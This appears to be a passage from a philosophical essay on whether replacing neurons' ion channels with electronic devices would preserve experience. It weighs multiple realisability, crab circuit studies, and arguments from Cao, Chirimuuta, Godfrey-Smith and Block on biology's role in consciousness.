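This is awkward for anyone who defends the hardware argument by appeal to multiple realisability. In every case where we know that the electrical role goes together with M, a protein channel in a living cell plays that role, so our evidence is like a sample of jade that contains only jadeite. The more a defender emphasises how different the realisers of a mental state can be, the less reason there is to infer anything about one realiser from another, as with Mckilliam's natural and artificial pacemakers.

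Fodor replied in *Special Sciences: Still Autonomous After All These Years* (1997). He argued that jade is just a name for either of two minerals, whereas pain is a kind in its own right with an open-ended range of realisers. He also pointed out that the sciences contain many reliable generalisations about things whose small-scale make-up varies greatly.

Even jade supports some generalisations. Jadeite and nephrite are both very tough, which is why carvers in Mesoamerica and China prized them, and someone who expects a new piece of jade to survive fine carving will usually be right. People grouped the two minerals together partly because both are tough, so we can infer toughness, but not density, from one to the other. The defender therefore needs to show that M is related to the electrical role as toughness is to jade. This is the same claim as premise 3, and Fodor's reply doesn't establish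 it.

### Matching the grain of description

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale doubted that the familiar examples show multiple realisation. In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999), they argued that philosophers find one mental state matching many brain states because they describe mental states more coarsely than brain states. If hunger is whatever makes an animal look for food, then people and octopuses share it. But people and octopuses behave quite differently when hungry, and a psychologist who described their mental states in as much detail as a neuroscientist describes their brains might not call those states the same.

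Bechtel and Mundale also appealed to scientific practice. In the early twentieth century, Korbinian Brodmann divided the cortex into numbered areas by the arrangement of its cells and compared these areas across species. Neuroscientists still study the visual system of macaques to learn about human vision. They could hardly do this if they treated every physical difference between two brains as a difference in kind.

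One reply is that a coarse description can be the right one. If "hungry" explains why both animals look for food, a psychologist has a reason to use it that doesn't depend on favouring a particular philosophical theory. A second reply is that macaques are close relatives of ours, so successful comparisons between them and us are little evidence about octopuses and even less about electronic devices.

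The demand for a matching grain is still reasonable, and it applies to the hardware argument. Described coarsely, a potassium channel and a dynamic clamp are both voltage-dependent conductances, so a defender of the argument doesn't need multiple realisability. Described finely, one is a protein pore and the other is an amplifier with a microcontroller, but then we should describe the experience finely too. We may be confident that a person with the device would still see red in some broad sense, but much less confident that they would see exactly the same shade with the same feel.

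### When two things do the same job differently

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro set out conditions for a genuine case of multiple realisation in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). In outline, they are:

1. One way of classifying things puts the two items in the same kind.
2. Another way of classifying puts them in different kinds.
3. The features that separate them in the second classification are among those that give them their place in the first.
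4. The difference between them is not just the variation that the first classification already recognises within the kind.

Corkscrews illustrate the conditions. A waiter's corkscrew pulls the cork with a single lever, and a winged one uses a pair of toothed arms. Both remove corks but in different ways, so they meet the third condition. A red corkscrew and a blue one do not, because colour has no part in removing corks. A steel lever and an aluminium one don't meet it either if both work simply by being rigid, so a change of material is not enough for multiple realisation.

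A dynamic clamp and a set of Kv3 channels probably meet the conditions for the electrical role. Both pass a current that depends on voltage in a certain way, but protein gates determine the current in the channels and a program calculates it in the clamp. This is an actual case, so we know the role is multiply realisable. We can't show that the mental property M meets even the first condition, because to put the two systems in the same mental kind, we would already have to know that the one with the clamp has M.

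The same difficulty affects comparisons between animals. Jon Mallatt and Todd Feinberg (2021) drew on Polger and Shapiro's work to ask whether consciousness is multiply realised in the animal kingdom. To find a case of multiple realisation, researchers have to decide which animals are conscious before comparing their brains.

### Fish and headless frogs

In *Fish and Microchips* (2019), the philosopher Matthias Michel thinks that this problem makes multiple realisability useless for settling whether fish feel pain. Fish behave in many ways as if they feel pain. They try to escape harmful stimuli, and painkillers reduce this response. After being injected with an irritant, they will leave an interesting tank for a bare one if the bare one's water contains a strong painkiller. Carp that have been hooked once avoid the place for months.

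Sceptics about fish pain argue that people need a neocortex to feel pain and that fish have none. The most common answer is multiple realisability. By Michel's count, eight of forty commentaries on one sceptical article gave some version of it. In one of them, the psychologist Riccardo Manzotti argued that what is necessary in mammals need not be necessary in every organism. He pointed out that birds need feathers to fly but bats don't.

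Michel objects that this answer works for far too many creatures. In 1853 the physiologist Eduard Pflüger reported that decapitated frogs could behave as if they had purposes. If someone put a drop of acid on a frog's thigh, the frog would try to rub it off with the foot on that side. If the experimenter then amputated that foot, the frog would try with the stump, hesitate, and use its other foot. Pflüger and George Henry Lewes concluded that the spinal cord could produce consciousness. David Ferrier and Thomas Huxley disagreed, and physiologists argued about it for half a century. Anyone who says that fish might realise pain in some unknown way without a cortex has to explain why a frog couldn't do so without a brain.

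Michel argues that no amount of data can show where multiple realisation stops, or even that pain is multiply realised at all. One could propose a limit, for example that only creatures with brains can feel pain. To test it, we would have to check whether all creatures in pain have brains. But we would need to know already which creatures are in pain, and that is what we were trying to find out.

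Michel is right that we can't prove where the limit lies, but we may have reasons to think it more likely in one place than another. Huxley pointed to people with severed spinal cords, whose legs may jerk away from a stimulus that they say they can't feel. This is evidence that a spinal cord can produce such movements without the person feeling pain, and we can use it without first knowing whether frogs are conscious. Someone who agrees with Lewes can reply that the cord feels something that the speaking brain does not. The evidence can make this less probable without ruling it out.

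Michel's diagnosis of the problem applies directly to hardware. Nociception, the nervous system's detection of damage, is defined by its function, as whatever is caused by certain harmful stimuli and then triggers protective behaviour. We can therefore check whether a fish or a robot has it, just as we can check whether a gadget removes corks. But Michel takes pain to be primarily a matter of how it feels, and nobody has yet reduced that feeling to a set of functions. If someone did, we could look for those functions in fish. Similarly, we can confirm with an electrode that a device plays a channel's role, but we have no comparable test for M.

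Michel also considers the inductive argument that pain is probably multiply realised because many other psychological states seem to be. He answers that researchers need to know how far the multiple realisation of pain extends, which this argument doesn't establish. It might give us some confidence that pain occurs in more than one kind of brain, but we still wouldn't know whether it occurs in one that contains microcontrollers.

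He does allow that we could find sufficient conditions for consciousness. The hardware argument needs such conditions, since under premise 3 the electrical role is sufficient. But the circularity he describes seems to be a problem for sufficient conditions too. To test whether a role is sufficient for pain outside mammals, we would already have to know whether the non-mammals that play it are in pain.

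### Minds beyond brains

Rouleau and Levin would accept much of what Michel regards as a drawback. They think that cognition, and possibly sentience, may occur in single cells, plants, fungi, engineered tissues and machines. Much of their evidence concerns learning. Slime moulds can change their responses based on past inputs in ways quantitatively indistinguishable from animal learning, yet biologists tend to call this "adaptation". Some non-neural organisms also learn associations between stimuli, and networks of molecules show similar responses. Rouleau and Levin object to using different words for the same process, and they want scientists to judge every system by its measurable responses, whatever its origin or composition.

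The argument from multiple realisability is persuasive for learning. If learning is a lasting change in response that depends on past inputs, then a slime mould that changes in this way has learned, even though it has no neurons. This definition is broad, though, since it also seems to cover a potassium channel, whose current depends on the voltage over the previous few milliseconds.

Their case for sentience is weaker, as they partly acknowledge. They say that mental states are private and that nobody can measure sentience directly, so scientists only infer it from things like behaviour. They discuss robots controlled by living neurons in a dish, which can behave as though they have goals. They write that we don't know whether such systems feel anything, because the same functional results could in principle occur without sentience. So the evidence that cognition is multiply realised does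 not show that sentience is too, though it does give us a reason not to dismiss unfamiliar systems just because of what they are made of.

### Twenty million model circuits

Multiple realisation is easier to study in something an electrode can record. Crabs and lobsters have a small cluster of neurons, the stomatogastric ganglion, that drives the muscles of the stomach. One of its outputs is the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts of spikes in a fixed order, repeating about every second and a half in lobsters.

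Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a simplified version of this circuit with three model neurons and seven synapses. Each neuron had five or six versions with different densities of ion channels, which gave 150 combinations of neurons. Each synapse could have one of five or six strengths between 0 and 100 nanosiemens, which gave 135,000 combinations of strengths. They simulated all 20,250,000 circuits that these combinations allowed.

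About 20 per cent of the circuits produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared 15 features of each rhythm, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of the total, all 15 features were within the lobsters' range. These circuits included all 150 combinations of neurons. Six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum, and only the seventh had to be weak. Two of the circuits had very similar rhythms even though every conductance that Prinz and colleagues compared differed at least threefold between them.

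This freedom is limited. Almost 98 per cent of the circuits failed the stricter test, so a working circuit needs a balanced combination of values, and a value that suits one circuit may ruin another. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025), a later modelling study, reports that changes in intrinsic conductances disrupt rhythmic function more easily, and the ion channels that the hardware argument replaces are conductances of this kind.

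The circuits were also only models. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of simulations can show how much real circuits vary. Measurements provide some independent support. Prinz and colleagues cite experiments in which the density of a given channel in recognisably the same neuron differed severalfold between animals.

### Alike in the cold, different in the heat

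If similar rhythms come from different underlying conductances, the differences might show up when conditions change. Temperature is a natural test, because the crab *Cancer borealis* lives in water that ranges from below 4 °C to more than 25 °C, and warmth speeds up its ion channels. Biologists measure this with a number called Q10, the factor by which a process speeds up for every 10 °C of warming. Over a change of ΔT degrees, the rate is multiplied by

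Q10^(ΔT/10)

Marder, Haddad and colleagues (2015), in *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?*, give values of 2 to 3 for the opening and closing of most voltage-gated channels. Small differences in Q10 soon add up:

| Q10 | Speed after warming by 3 °C | Speed after warming by 15 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect of temperature) | 1.00 times | 1.00 times |
| 2 | 1.23 times | 2.83 times |
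| 3 | 1.39 times | 5.20 times |

Two channels that match perfectly at 10 °C but have Q10 values of 2 and 3 will differ in speed by a factor of 1.8 at 25 °C. A dynamic clamp whose program does not adjust for temperature has a Q10 of 1, so it would be slower than both channels at 25 °C.

As the water warms, the rhythm of the crab's circuit gets faster, but the neurons keep firing at the same points in the cycle. At higher temperatures the rhythm breaks down, or "crashes", in ways that differ between animals. Marder and colleagues show a preparation with a normal rhythm at 11 °C. At 31 °C one group of neurons had fallen silent, another had almost stopped and a third was firing continuously. The normal rhythm came back when the preparation cooled.

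In *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013) isolated the pacemaker neurons and warmed them from 7 °C to 31 °C. Above 23 °C, some sped up, some slowed down and many stopped, apparently in two distinct ways.

Results for acidity are similar. Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018), in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly*, tested the stomach circuit in 15 preparations and the circuit that drives the heart in another 15. They changed the pH of the surrounding fluid in steps, down to 5.5 and up to 10.4. Both rhythms were generally robust between pH 6.1 and 8.8, a 500-fold range in hydrogen ion concentration, but outside that range responses varied widely between animals. Strong acid disrupted the stomach rhythm more, and strong alkali disrupted the heart rhythm more, although the two ganglia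 express almost the same set of ion channel genes. So knowing which channel types a circuit has isn't enough to predict how it will respond.

Haley and colleagues say the differences between animals almost certainly come from differences in their conductances. They did not measure those conductances, but the inference is reasonable given the earlier work.

Hampton, Kedia and Marder (2024), in *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations*, combined the two stresses in preparations from 29 crabs. They warmed 15 at normal pH, 8 in acid and 6 in alkali. Below 23 °C the rhythm kept its normal three-part pattern in all three groups, but it broke down at lower temperatures in acid or alkali than at normal pH. At 23 °C, two acid and two alkaline preparations spent more than 5 per cent of the time in weakened or disrupted activity, while none at normal pH did.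 A circuit that passes separate tests of temperature and acidity can therefore still fail when both change together.

### Two kinds or one

Whether the crab and lobster circuits are a case of multiple realisation depends on which differences we count. Some differences clearly fail Polger and Shapiro's fourth condition. In the simulations by Prinz and colleagues, fast and slow rhythms used different versions of the pacemaker neuron, so the difference in neurons accompanies a difference in rhythm. But in groups of circuits that agreed to within 10 per cent on all 15 features, most synapse strengths still covered the whole range. Those differences affect how the circuit produces its rhythm, so they satisfy the third condition.

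The second condition is the difficult one. The circuits contain the same types of neuron and channel in different amounts, and a neuroscientist would ordinarily call them all pyloric circuits. They seem more like batches of a stew with different proportions of carrot and onion than like a waiter's corkscrew and a winged one. Work on models of single neurons supports this reading. According to *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* (2020), researchers have shown that the sets of conductances that produce the same activity in such a neuron are connected, so one could change one working neuron into another in small steps without losing the activity along the way. However, some of the working circuits in the 2004 simulations had a synapse of zero strength, so they lacked a connection that others had.

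Alonso and Marder (2020), in *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, provide a better candidate for multiple realisation. They found 36 models that kept their rhythm from 10 °C to 25 °C, each with its own values for 31 conductances. Warming changed the currents differently across models. A calcium-dependent potassium current in the pacemaker neuron grew sixfold in one model and shrank slightly in another. A current that helped to end each burst at 10 °C might no longer do so at 25 °C, because another current did so instead. This looks like the same job done by a different mechanism. If so, a single circuit realises its rhythm in different ways when cold and when warm, and removing one of its currents can have quite different effects at the two temperatures.

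On balance, most of this evidence shows variation within one kind, with a few borderline cases of multiple realisation. Even the best of these cases concerns a rhythm in a crab's stomach, which is defined by its function, and every real circuit was made of living neurons. The experiments give no evidence on whether silicon could replace protein, or whether M would survive if it did.

### Alike over what range

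These findings do bear on premise 2, which is limited to functional equivalence over a stated range of conditions. A device tested in a slice of brain at one temperature and one pH may match its channel perfectly under those conditions but no others. Varying each condition separately is not enough either, as the experiments with heat and acid show.

A defender of the hardware argument has to choose the range. A natural choice is the range in which the person would remain conscious. A very wide range would be unreasonable, since nobody thinks your present headache depends on what your brain would do at 60 °C. The range in which consciousness continues is much narrower for people than for crabs. Hampton and colleagues note that a rise of 4 °C in body temperature can cause convulsions and death, and that metabolic and respiratory disorders can be fatal if they push a person's pH below 7.0 or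 above 7.8.

Even within this narrow range, a device with fixed timing would not always match a channel. A fever that raises body temperature by 3 °C makes a channel with a Q10 of 3 open and close 39 per cent faster. An engineer could add a thermometer and adjust the program. Each such addition makes the device a better match, but it also makes the role harder for anything except a channel to fill, a problem that the philosopher Rosa Cao has emphasised.

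## Physical details that the electrical role leaves out

Suppose a device passes exactly the current that a potassium channel would have passed at every moment. Someone can still object that the channel had some other effect on its surroundings that the device lacks. They can also object that even a device with all the channel's effects would not be enough, because what happens inside the part also matters.

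We can call these the missing-effect objection and the material objection. Pelczar draws a similar distinction in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*. On his reading, Rosa Cao thinks biology matters because it does things that nothing else can do, while Ned Block thinks it makes a further, non-functional contribution to consciousness.

If the missing-effect objection is right, we can add the effect to the role, and the hardware argument may still work for a device that fills this fuller role. A fuller role is more likely to be sufficient for M but harder for a device to match. If the material objection is right, no improvement to the device will help, because playing a role is not enough. We can tell which objection a critic is making by asking whether they would drop it if an engineer added the effect they say is missing.

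### What else a channel does

Calcium channels have the clearest effect beyond the electrical one. A resting neuron keeps its free calcium at about 0.1 micromolar, roughly one ten-thousandth of the concentration outside. Suppose enough charge enters a branch 1 micrometre wide to raise its voltage by 10 mV. If sodium carries the charge, the sodium concentration inside rises by about 4 micromolar, an increase of 0.04 per cent. If calcium carries it, only half as many ions enter, because each has twice the charge, but they add about 2 micromolar, which is twenty times the resting level.

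Proteins bind most of this calcium almost at once, and some of them act as switches. At a synapse, one such protein makes packets of transmitter fuse with the membrane and release their contents in less than a millisecond. Elsewhere, calcium activates enzymes that strengthen a synapse over minutes, or changes which genes the cell uses over hours. An engineer could in principle build a device that releases calcium on command. The device would have to release it within tens of nanometres of the transmitter packets and refill its supply, so it would need a pore and a source of calcium, much like the channel it replaced.

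A potassium channel has a milder effect of this kind. The potassium it lets out collects in the narrow gaps between cells and makes neighbouring neurons slightly easier to excite, until other cells take it up. When a dynamic clamp imitates the channel, the charge leaves through the electrode, so the potassium never reaches those gaps.

Calcium also switches on an enzyme that makes nitric oxide, a gas that passes through membranes and acts on nearby cells without a synapse. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, cites studies of nitric oxide and other transmitters that diffuse beyond the synapse, as well as work on astrocytes, brain cells that help regulate synapses. In fruit flies, astrocytes directly control startle responses and movement towards or away from chemicals. A device that replaced a channel could leave the cell to make the gas, as long as it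 let in the calcium that starts the process, but a device that replaced the whole neuron would have to make or store nitric oxide and detect the gas coming from its neighbours.

Some channels also act as sensors. A potassium channel called TREK-1 opens more readily when the membrane warms up or stretches. Stretching has this effect because tension favours a wider shape of the protein, which conducts better. Electronics can reproduce this sensitivity fairly easily, since thermometers and strain gauges are cheap and a program can use their readings. The main difficulty is size, because the membrane is only about 5 nanometres thick and its tension can differ from one patch to the next.

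The cell also has to pump back the ions that its channels let through. For each molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, a pump moves three sodium ions out and two potassium ions in. Cao points out that neurons and astrocytes use ATP as a signal as well as a fuel. ATP also breaks down into adenosine, which makes many neurons less active, and caffeine keeps people awake mainly by blocking adenosine's receptors. A device that runs on a battery and moves no sodium leaves the cell with less pumping to do, so it may slightly alter these signals. To avoid this, the device would have to give the cell the same ions to pump.

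Over days or weeks, a neuron also breaks down and replaces most of its proteins, including its channels, and it adjusts the numbers of channels and receptors to keep its firing near a target rate. It can't break down a device this way, though it may change its remaining channels to compensate for the device's errors. A program could easily imitate the adjustment by tracking the neuron's average firing rate. Responding to the cell's own signals would be much harder, because the device would have to detect the molecules that carry them.

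Finally, current that enters a neuron at one place leaves at another and returns through the fluid outside. The fluid resists the current, so small voltages appear there and affect neighbouring cells. This is called ephaptic coupling. The fields around active neurons are often about 1 millivolt per millimetre, which shifts a neighbour's membrane voltage by a few tenths of a millivolt at most. Many resting neurons need a rise of 10 mV or more to fire, so the field alone would not make them fire, but it can advance or delay a spike that was about to happen. It matters most when many neurons are active together. A device that passes the right current across the same patch of membrane also produces nearly the same field. A dynamic clamp does not, because its current flows to a wire in the surrounding fluid instead of looping back to the cell.

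### A role that only a neuron could fill

None of these effects looks impossible to copy by itself, but Cao argues that copying them together is much harder. Evolution built the brain's signalling out of processes that cells already used to stay alive, so the same molecules often take part in both. Many kinds of thing can do a mouse trap's one job, but a neuron does a great many jobs at once with the same parts, and each job further restricts what those parts can be. Cao therefore thinks that Putnam's bet on multiple realisation looks much less likely to be right once we know how much a neuron does.

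Cao argues that a different material cannot always produce an equivalent output. A chess program can announce its move in speech or on a screen, but only because the players can translate either form into a move. Nothing in a neuron translates a channel's output in this way. The protein that releases transmitter responds to calcium, so an electrical pulse representing calcium has no effect on it unless some other part translates the pulse.

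A brain's function can constrain even properties that don't contribute to it. The brain's pinkish-grey colour does nothing for thought, but Cao thinks that probably no set of materials could look green and do everything a brain does. The fact that a material seems irrelevant on its own therefore doesn't show that it can be replaced.

Cao's argument is about whether anything other than a brain could have a brain's functional organisation. She leaves open whether experience depends on that organisation alone, and says her argument is compatible with Chalmers's principle that systems with the same organisation have the same experiences. She is also agnostic, or even optimistic, about copying a very specific capacity under restricted conditions, because fewer properties then matter. Replacing one potassium channel for an hour is a much more restricted task than replacing a brain, so her argument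 is a much stronger objection to the whole-system claim than to the contribution claim.

Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, credits Cao with changing his mind and adds that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate in another material doesn't really make sense. For example, if a process in the duplicate lasts a millisecond longer, it is slightly different, and there is no fact about how much delay a "perfect" duplicate may have. Two systems can only be more or less alike in function. The definition of functional equivalence used here allows for this by requiring a stated accuracy, but anyone who applies it still has to justify the accuracy they choose.

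Neurons are noisy, so the same input produces somewhat different responses on different occasions. Chalmers has suggested that a substitute is close enough if its response falls within that range, since the neuron might have responded the same way. Godfrey-Smith replies that neurons keep changing as a result of their own activity, so small differences accumulate over time.

How much timing errors accumulate depends on whether they are constant or random. Suppose a device makes every interval between a self-pacing neuron's spikes 0.01 milliseconds too long. After 10,000 spikes, the neuron is 100 milliseconds late. If each error is instead equally likely to lengthen or shorten the interval, the errors mostly cancel, and the typical discrepancy after 10,000 spikes is √10,000 × 0.01, or 1 millisecond. Chalmers's standard works well for random errors but is too loose for constant ones, even when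 each is small enough to pass for noise. But a brain would also drift from its original course if its own noise had been different, and nobody thinks this threatens its experiences. Drift therefore matters only if it takes the brain into states that its ordinary variation would not.

### Chips without chemistry

Engineers model "neuromorphic" chips on the brain, often hoping to use less energy. The brain runs on about 17 watts, while a large computing cluster may use 2 million watts. Chirimuuta, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), objects that such chips are brain-like only if we ignore chemical signalling and treat the brain's activity as a pattern of spikes. A spike usually leads to the release of a transmitter, whose effect depends on the shapes of particular molecules, so the brain's electrical activity is not a separate system from its chemistry.

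Chirimuuta proposes a test for whether a system's abilities depend on its material in practice. They are practically independent of the material if there is a formal description of the system that meets two conditions:

1. People could feasibly implement the description in a fundamentally different material.
2. The description is rich enough to account for everything the system has been observed to do.

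Cao argues that no description of the brain is likely to meet both conditions. Existing artificial neural networks meet the first but not the second, because they leave out the chemistry that learning in animals depends on. A description of every molecule might meet the second, but it would take far too much computation to run. Cao notes that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes a lot of computation.

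Chirimuuta also gives a reason to expect this result. If you signal with your forearm using only "up" and "down", each position carries one bit of information, but if you use sixteen angles that a friend can reliably tell apart, each carries four. The second code carries more information because it uses more of what an arm can do, which also makes it harder to transfer to a flag or a candle. Nervous systems use a lot of energy, so evolution would have favoured codes that save energy by exploiting whatever living cells can do, including slow chemical reactions that use less of it than spikes.

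The philosopher Zoe Drayson objects that this argument misunderstands the claim that computation is independent of its medium. She accepts that the properties of neurons affect how they compute, but says that to compute is to implement a formal system, which doesn't depend on any particular material. Chirimuuta replies that people designed digital computers to implement formal systems, but brains did not evolve for that purpose. Leaving details out of a model of the brain doesn't show that the brain implements a formal system. Even if the brain does implement one, that is of little use if a copy would need a data centre the size of Asia.

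Chirimuuta makes a good case that the brain uses its chemistry, but the case that it uses nearly every physical detail is weaker. Animals need circuits that are reliable as well as energy-efficient, and a reliable circuit often has to keep working when its details vary. The crab and lobster circuits described earlier produce similar rhythms with very different conductances. Chirimuuta herself cites a study in which an extremely simplified model of the visual cortex did surprisingly well against a more detailed one. Her argument from energy use also has little force against a device that replaces one channel, because the device can run on external power, while an animal has to fuel billions of neurons from its food.

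### The forum case against artificial neurons

Parra (2025), in *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"* on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a broader case against the idea of such neurons. He once relied on the idea as a reason to care about digital minds, but now thinks it depends on what the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff calls "cartoon neurons", which add up their inputs and either fire or don't. Real neurons also compute in their branches, respond to electric fields and rearrange their internal scaffolding.

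Parra considers two defences of the idea. The first is that the extra complexity is irrelevant. He replies that anyone who claims this has the burden of proof, and that speed is part of what a system does. A self-driving car that takes seconds instead of milliseconds to recognise pedestrians has not done the same job. The second is that engineers could, with enough effort, include as much detail as necessary. Parra replies that a simulation is valid only for the effects its designers put in. A good simulation of flowing water won't show what happens if someone fires a beam of electrons through the water. He thinks simulating everything, including fields that spread at the speed of light, could take longer than the age of the universe even for some simple systems.

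These points are much stronger against a program that simulates a brain than against a physical part. A device that passes current through the fluid in a brain doesn't need to calculate the resulting field, because the current produces it. Dynamic clamps already update 100,000 times a second, so speed isn't a serious obstacle for a single channel.

Parra also appeals to quantum physics, citing a finding that xenon is a much less effective anaesthetic when its atoms have nuclear spin, a quantum property. Xenon isotopes are almost identical chemically, so this would show that a tiny physical detail can affect consciousness. But even if the finding is right, it concerns how a gas acts on the brain, and the effect shows up in whether an animal stays awake. It gives no reason to think that a brain without xenon relies on spin.

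In the comments on the post, Mitchell Porter, who once worked for Hameroff and sympathises with quantum theories of mind, said that these theories still lack evidence. He also pointed out that extra processes in neurons don't refute the computational theory of mind, since they may only show that a simulation needs finer detail. Parra answered that if consciousness is a substance, any emulation that leaves out finer levels is by definition not that substance. This differs from the post's main objection, which is that artificial neurons would lack some of the effects of real ones. Parra's answer implies that even a copy with all the same effects could be the wrong stuff. Evidence about electric fields or speed supports only the post's main objection.

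Another commenter, VictorW, thought that we should first settle whether silicon can support consciousness in theory, and that practical difficulties, such as whether there is enough silicon on Earth, are irrelevant to that question. This is a fair reply to someone asking what is possible in principle. But premise 2 is about a device that plays the channel's role, and a device that nobody could ever build can't do that.

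Derek Shiller raised a different problem. Our beliefs about consciousness presumably depend on the facts about it. Those beliefs affect what we say, so they involve large-scale brain activity. If the facts about consciousness were facts about quantum effects, those effects would have to influence that activity in a very specific way, and Shiller saw no obvious mechanism for this. Parra expected the mechanism to be far from obvious and suggested that entanglement might explain how experiences are unified. That doesn't yet explain how entanglement would lead anyone to say they are conscious.

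### Deciding which details matter

A functionalist can agree that a neuron does everything on Cao's list and still think that most of it has nothing to do with the mind. In the comments on *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), the blogger SelfAwarePatterns compares neurons with muscles. A muscle can't work without its complex molecular machinery, but for centuries much simpler machines have done work that once needed muscle.

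Pelczar takes this reply further than most, arguing that two brains have the same mental properties if their outputs to the body depend in the same way on their inputs from it, whatever lies between. On this view, leaving out nitric oxide would matter only if it eventually changed what the motor neurons did. An apparent counterexample is Blockhead, a thought experiment in which a computer controls a body by looking up every response in an enormous set of tables. Most people doubt that such a system has a mind. Cao thinks that the laws of nature rule it out, and a simple calculation supports her. A body with only 300 on-off sensors has 2³⁰⁰ possible sensory states at a given moment, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

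Most functionalists think some of what happens between input and output matters and some doesn't. To sort these details fairly, functionalists and their opponents both need a method that doesn't assume functionalism is true or false.

Timing helps rule out some of these details. If M is seeing a flash of red, which takes a few hundred milliseconds, then protein turnover over the following week can't contribute to it. Past turnover explains why the neuron has its present channels, but a device with the right properties now can pass the right current without that history. Cao accepts that if we are concerned only with hundreds of milliseconds, we may be able to ignore the brain's capacity to rewire itself, though she adds that faster kinds of self-adjustment may still matter. Fields and calcium-triggered release also act quickly enough that they could matter. For a mental property such as remembering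 a friend's face, the slower processes could matter too.

Researchers can narrow the list further by blocking one process, leaving the others as they were, and testing whether people lose the abilities that normally accompany consciousness. If blocking nitric oxide had no effect on what people could perceive, report or learn over the next minute, that would be evidence that nitric oxide doesn't matter to their experience during that minute. Both sides could accept this evidence without assuming their own theories. This method fits Mckilliam's proposal that the relevant mechanisms are those that best explain why these abilities come and go together.

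But people can report a change in experience only by moving muscles, and muscles respond to neurons firing. If a detail never affects firing, removing it can't change any report, even if it changes the experience. So such experiments can support or weaken the missing-effect objection, but they can't test the material objection.

Shiller's point about belief gives functionalists a further argument here. Suppose the protein inside a channel mattered to experience, but a device could replace it without changing the firing of any neuron. The person would still believe that her experience was the same, and she would be wrong. It is uncomfortable to hold that our beliefs about experience could be so insensitive to the facts. A defender of the material objection can answer that in an ordinary brain the living process is the experience and also causes the belief, so the belief depends on the facts.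 Something else causes the belief only in the altered brain. This answer is coherent, but the person with the device still could not discover the difference.

### Living cells and brain waves

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth takes seriously the possibility that consciousness depends on our being alive. A living body has to keep its temperature, blood chemistry and energy supply within narrow limits, and its cells continually rebuild themselves. Gardels (2026), in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, describes Seth's prize-winning essay on the subject as a challenge to the idea that complex computation can give rise to consciousness.

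In response to the idea that metabolism and bodily regulation play a special role, *Can artificial systems become conscious?* accepts that a simulated metabolism differs physically from a real one, and that the difference might matter. But it points out that this does not show that biology is necessary, because a physically different process may still perform a similar function. Seth's position may also be less restrictive than its name suggests. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* describes it as a form of "substrate flexibility", between the view that any suitable organisation is enough and the view that only biology is.

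Even if having a mental property depends on being alive, the contribution claim could still be true in the simplest hardware case. Someone with one artificial potassium channel is as alive as someone with an artificial pacemaker, and their other cells still regulate and rebuild themselves. A brain built entirely of devices might not count as alive unless the devices also maintained themselves as cells do.

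Godfrey-Smith has also called the line between the brain's information processing and its metabolism "porous", in a 2016 paper that Chirimuuta quotes. In his 2023 talk, he puts more weight on the large-scale electrical rhythms that appear in brain wave recordings than on metabolism. These rhythms come largely from ion movements that are too weak to trigger spikes. He conjectures that felt experience depends on this diffuse activity combined with the more targeted signals that pass through synapses.

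Part of his evidence comes from Bruno van Swinderen's work on fruit flies. In one study, researchers moved a shape through a fly's field of view and recorded a rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles a second in its brain. The rhythm varied with the object's shape and with reward. It became much weaker in a sleep-like state, while a slower response did not. In a later study, two objects flickered at different rates, so recordings showed which one the fly was attending to. Flies usually prefer the larger object. When the experimenters activated a reward circuit to make the smaller one attractive, the flies tended to attend to it instead, and the brain's own fast rhythm synchronized with that object's flicker.

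Godfrey-Smith also observes that sights, sounds, posture, mood and energy form a single overall way of feeling at any moment, and that a change in one can change how the rest feel. A pattern of activity that spreads across the brain and responds to many influences at once would help to explain this.

The fly experiments link the rhythms to attention, but it is uncertain whether the rhythms are also linked to experience. Block has asked why, if such rhythms matter so much, the flicker of electric lights doesn't have obvious effects on us, which Godfrey-Smith calls a good question. Part of the answer may be that ordinary mains lighting flickers 100 or 120 times a second, much faster than these rhythms. A bright light flashing about ten times a second does make many people see colours and patterns, even with their eyes closed.

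Godfrey-Smith's view is a clear case of the missing-effect objection. He allows that an artificial system could be conscious if it really had such rhythms, and thinks it might not need to be alive or made of the same materials as animals. A chip that copies only spikes would omit the rhythms, but a device that copies a channel's current at every voltage would preserve the channel's contribution to them, because the channel's electrical role includes the weak currents between spikes.

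### Electrical signals into chemical ones

Block is more concerned with what happens when a signal passes from one neuron to another. In most cases, an electrical signal becomes a chemical one at a synapse and then an electrical one again. In a 2022 comment that Pelczar quotes, Block says that the only systems we are sure are sentient process information mainly this way, and that we would be foolish to think this fact unimportant.

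That fact is a reason for caution about machines, but it is weak evidence that the chemistry is essential. The systems we are sure about also share a particular kind of organisation, grew from embryos and contain DNA. As with jade, we can't tell which of these features matters from a sample in which they always occur together.

Block develops the idea in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2026). According to SelfAwarePatterns, Block distinguishes the brain's computations from the "subcomputational" processes that carry them out, and suggests that consciousness may require some of those processes. He considers what chemical synapses make possible, such as inhibition and learning, but concedes that electrical synapses can also inhibit. He concludes that if biology is crucial, explaining why will take a breakthrough.

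SelfAwarePatterns agrees with the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau that Block's proposal lacks a mechanism. If the chemistry affects the mind by changing which neurons fire, anything else that changed their firing in the same way should have the same effect. If it affects the mind in some other way, Block needs to explain how. The blog also questions the distinction between a computation and whatever carries it out, since the latter plays its own causal role at a lower level. If we counted that role as part of the function, Block's objection would be about a missing effect.

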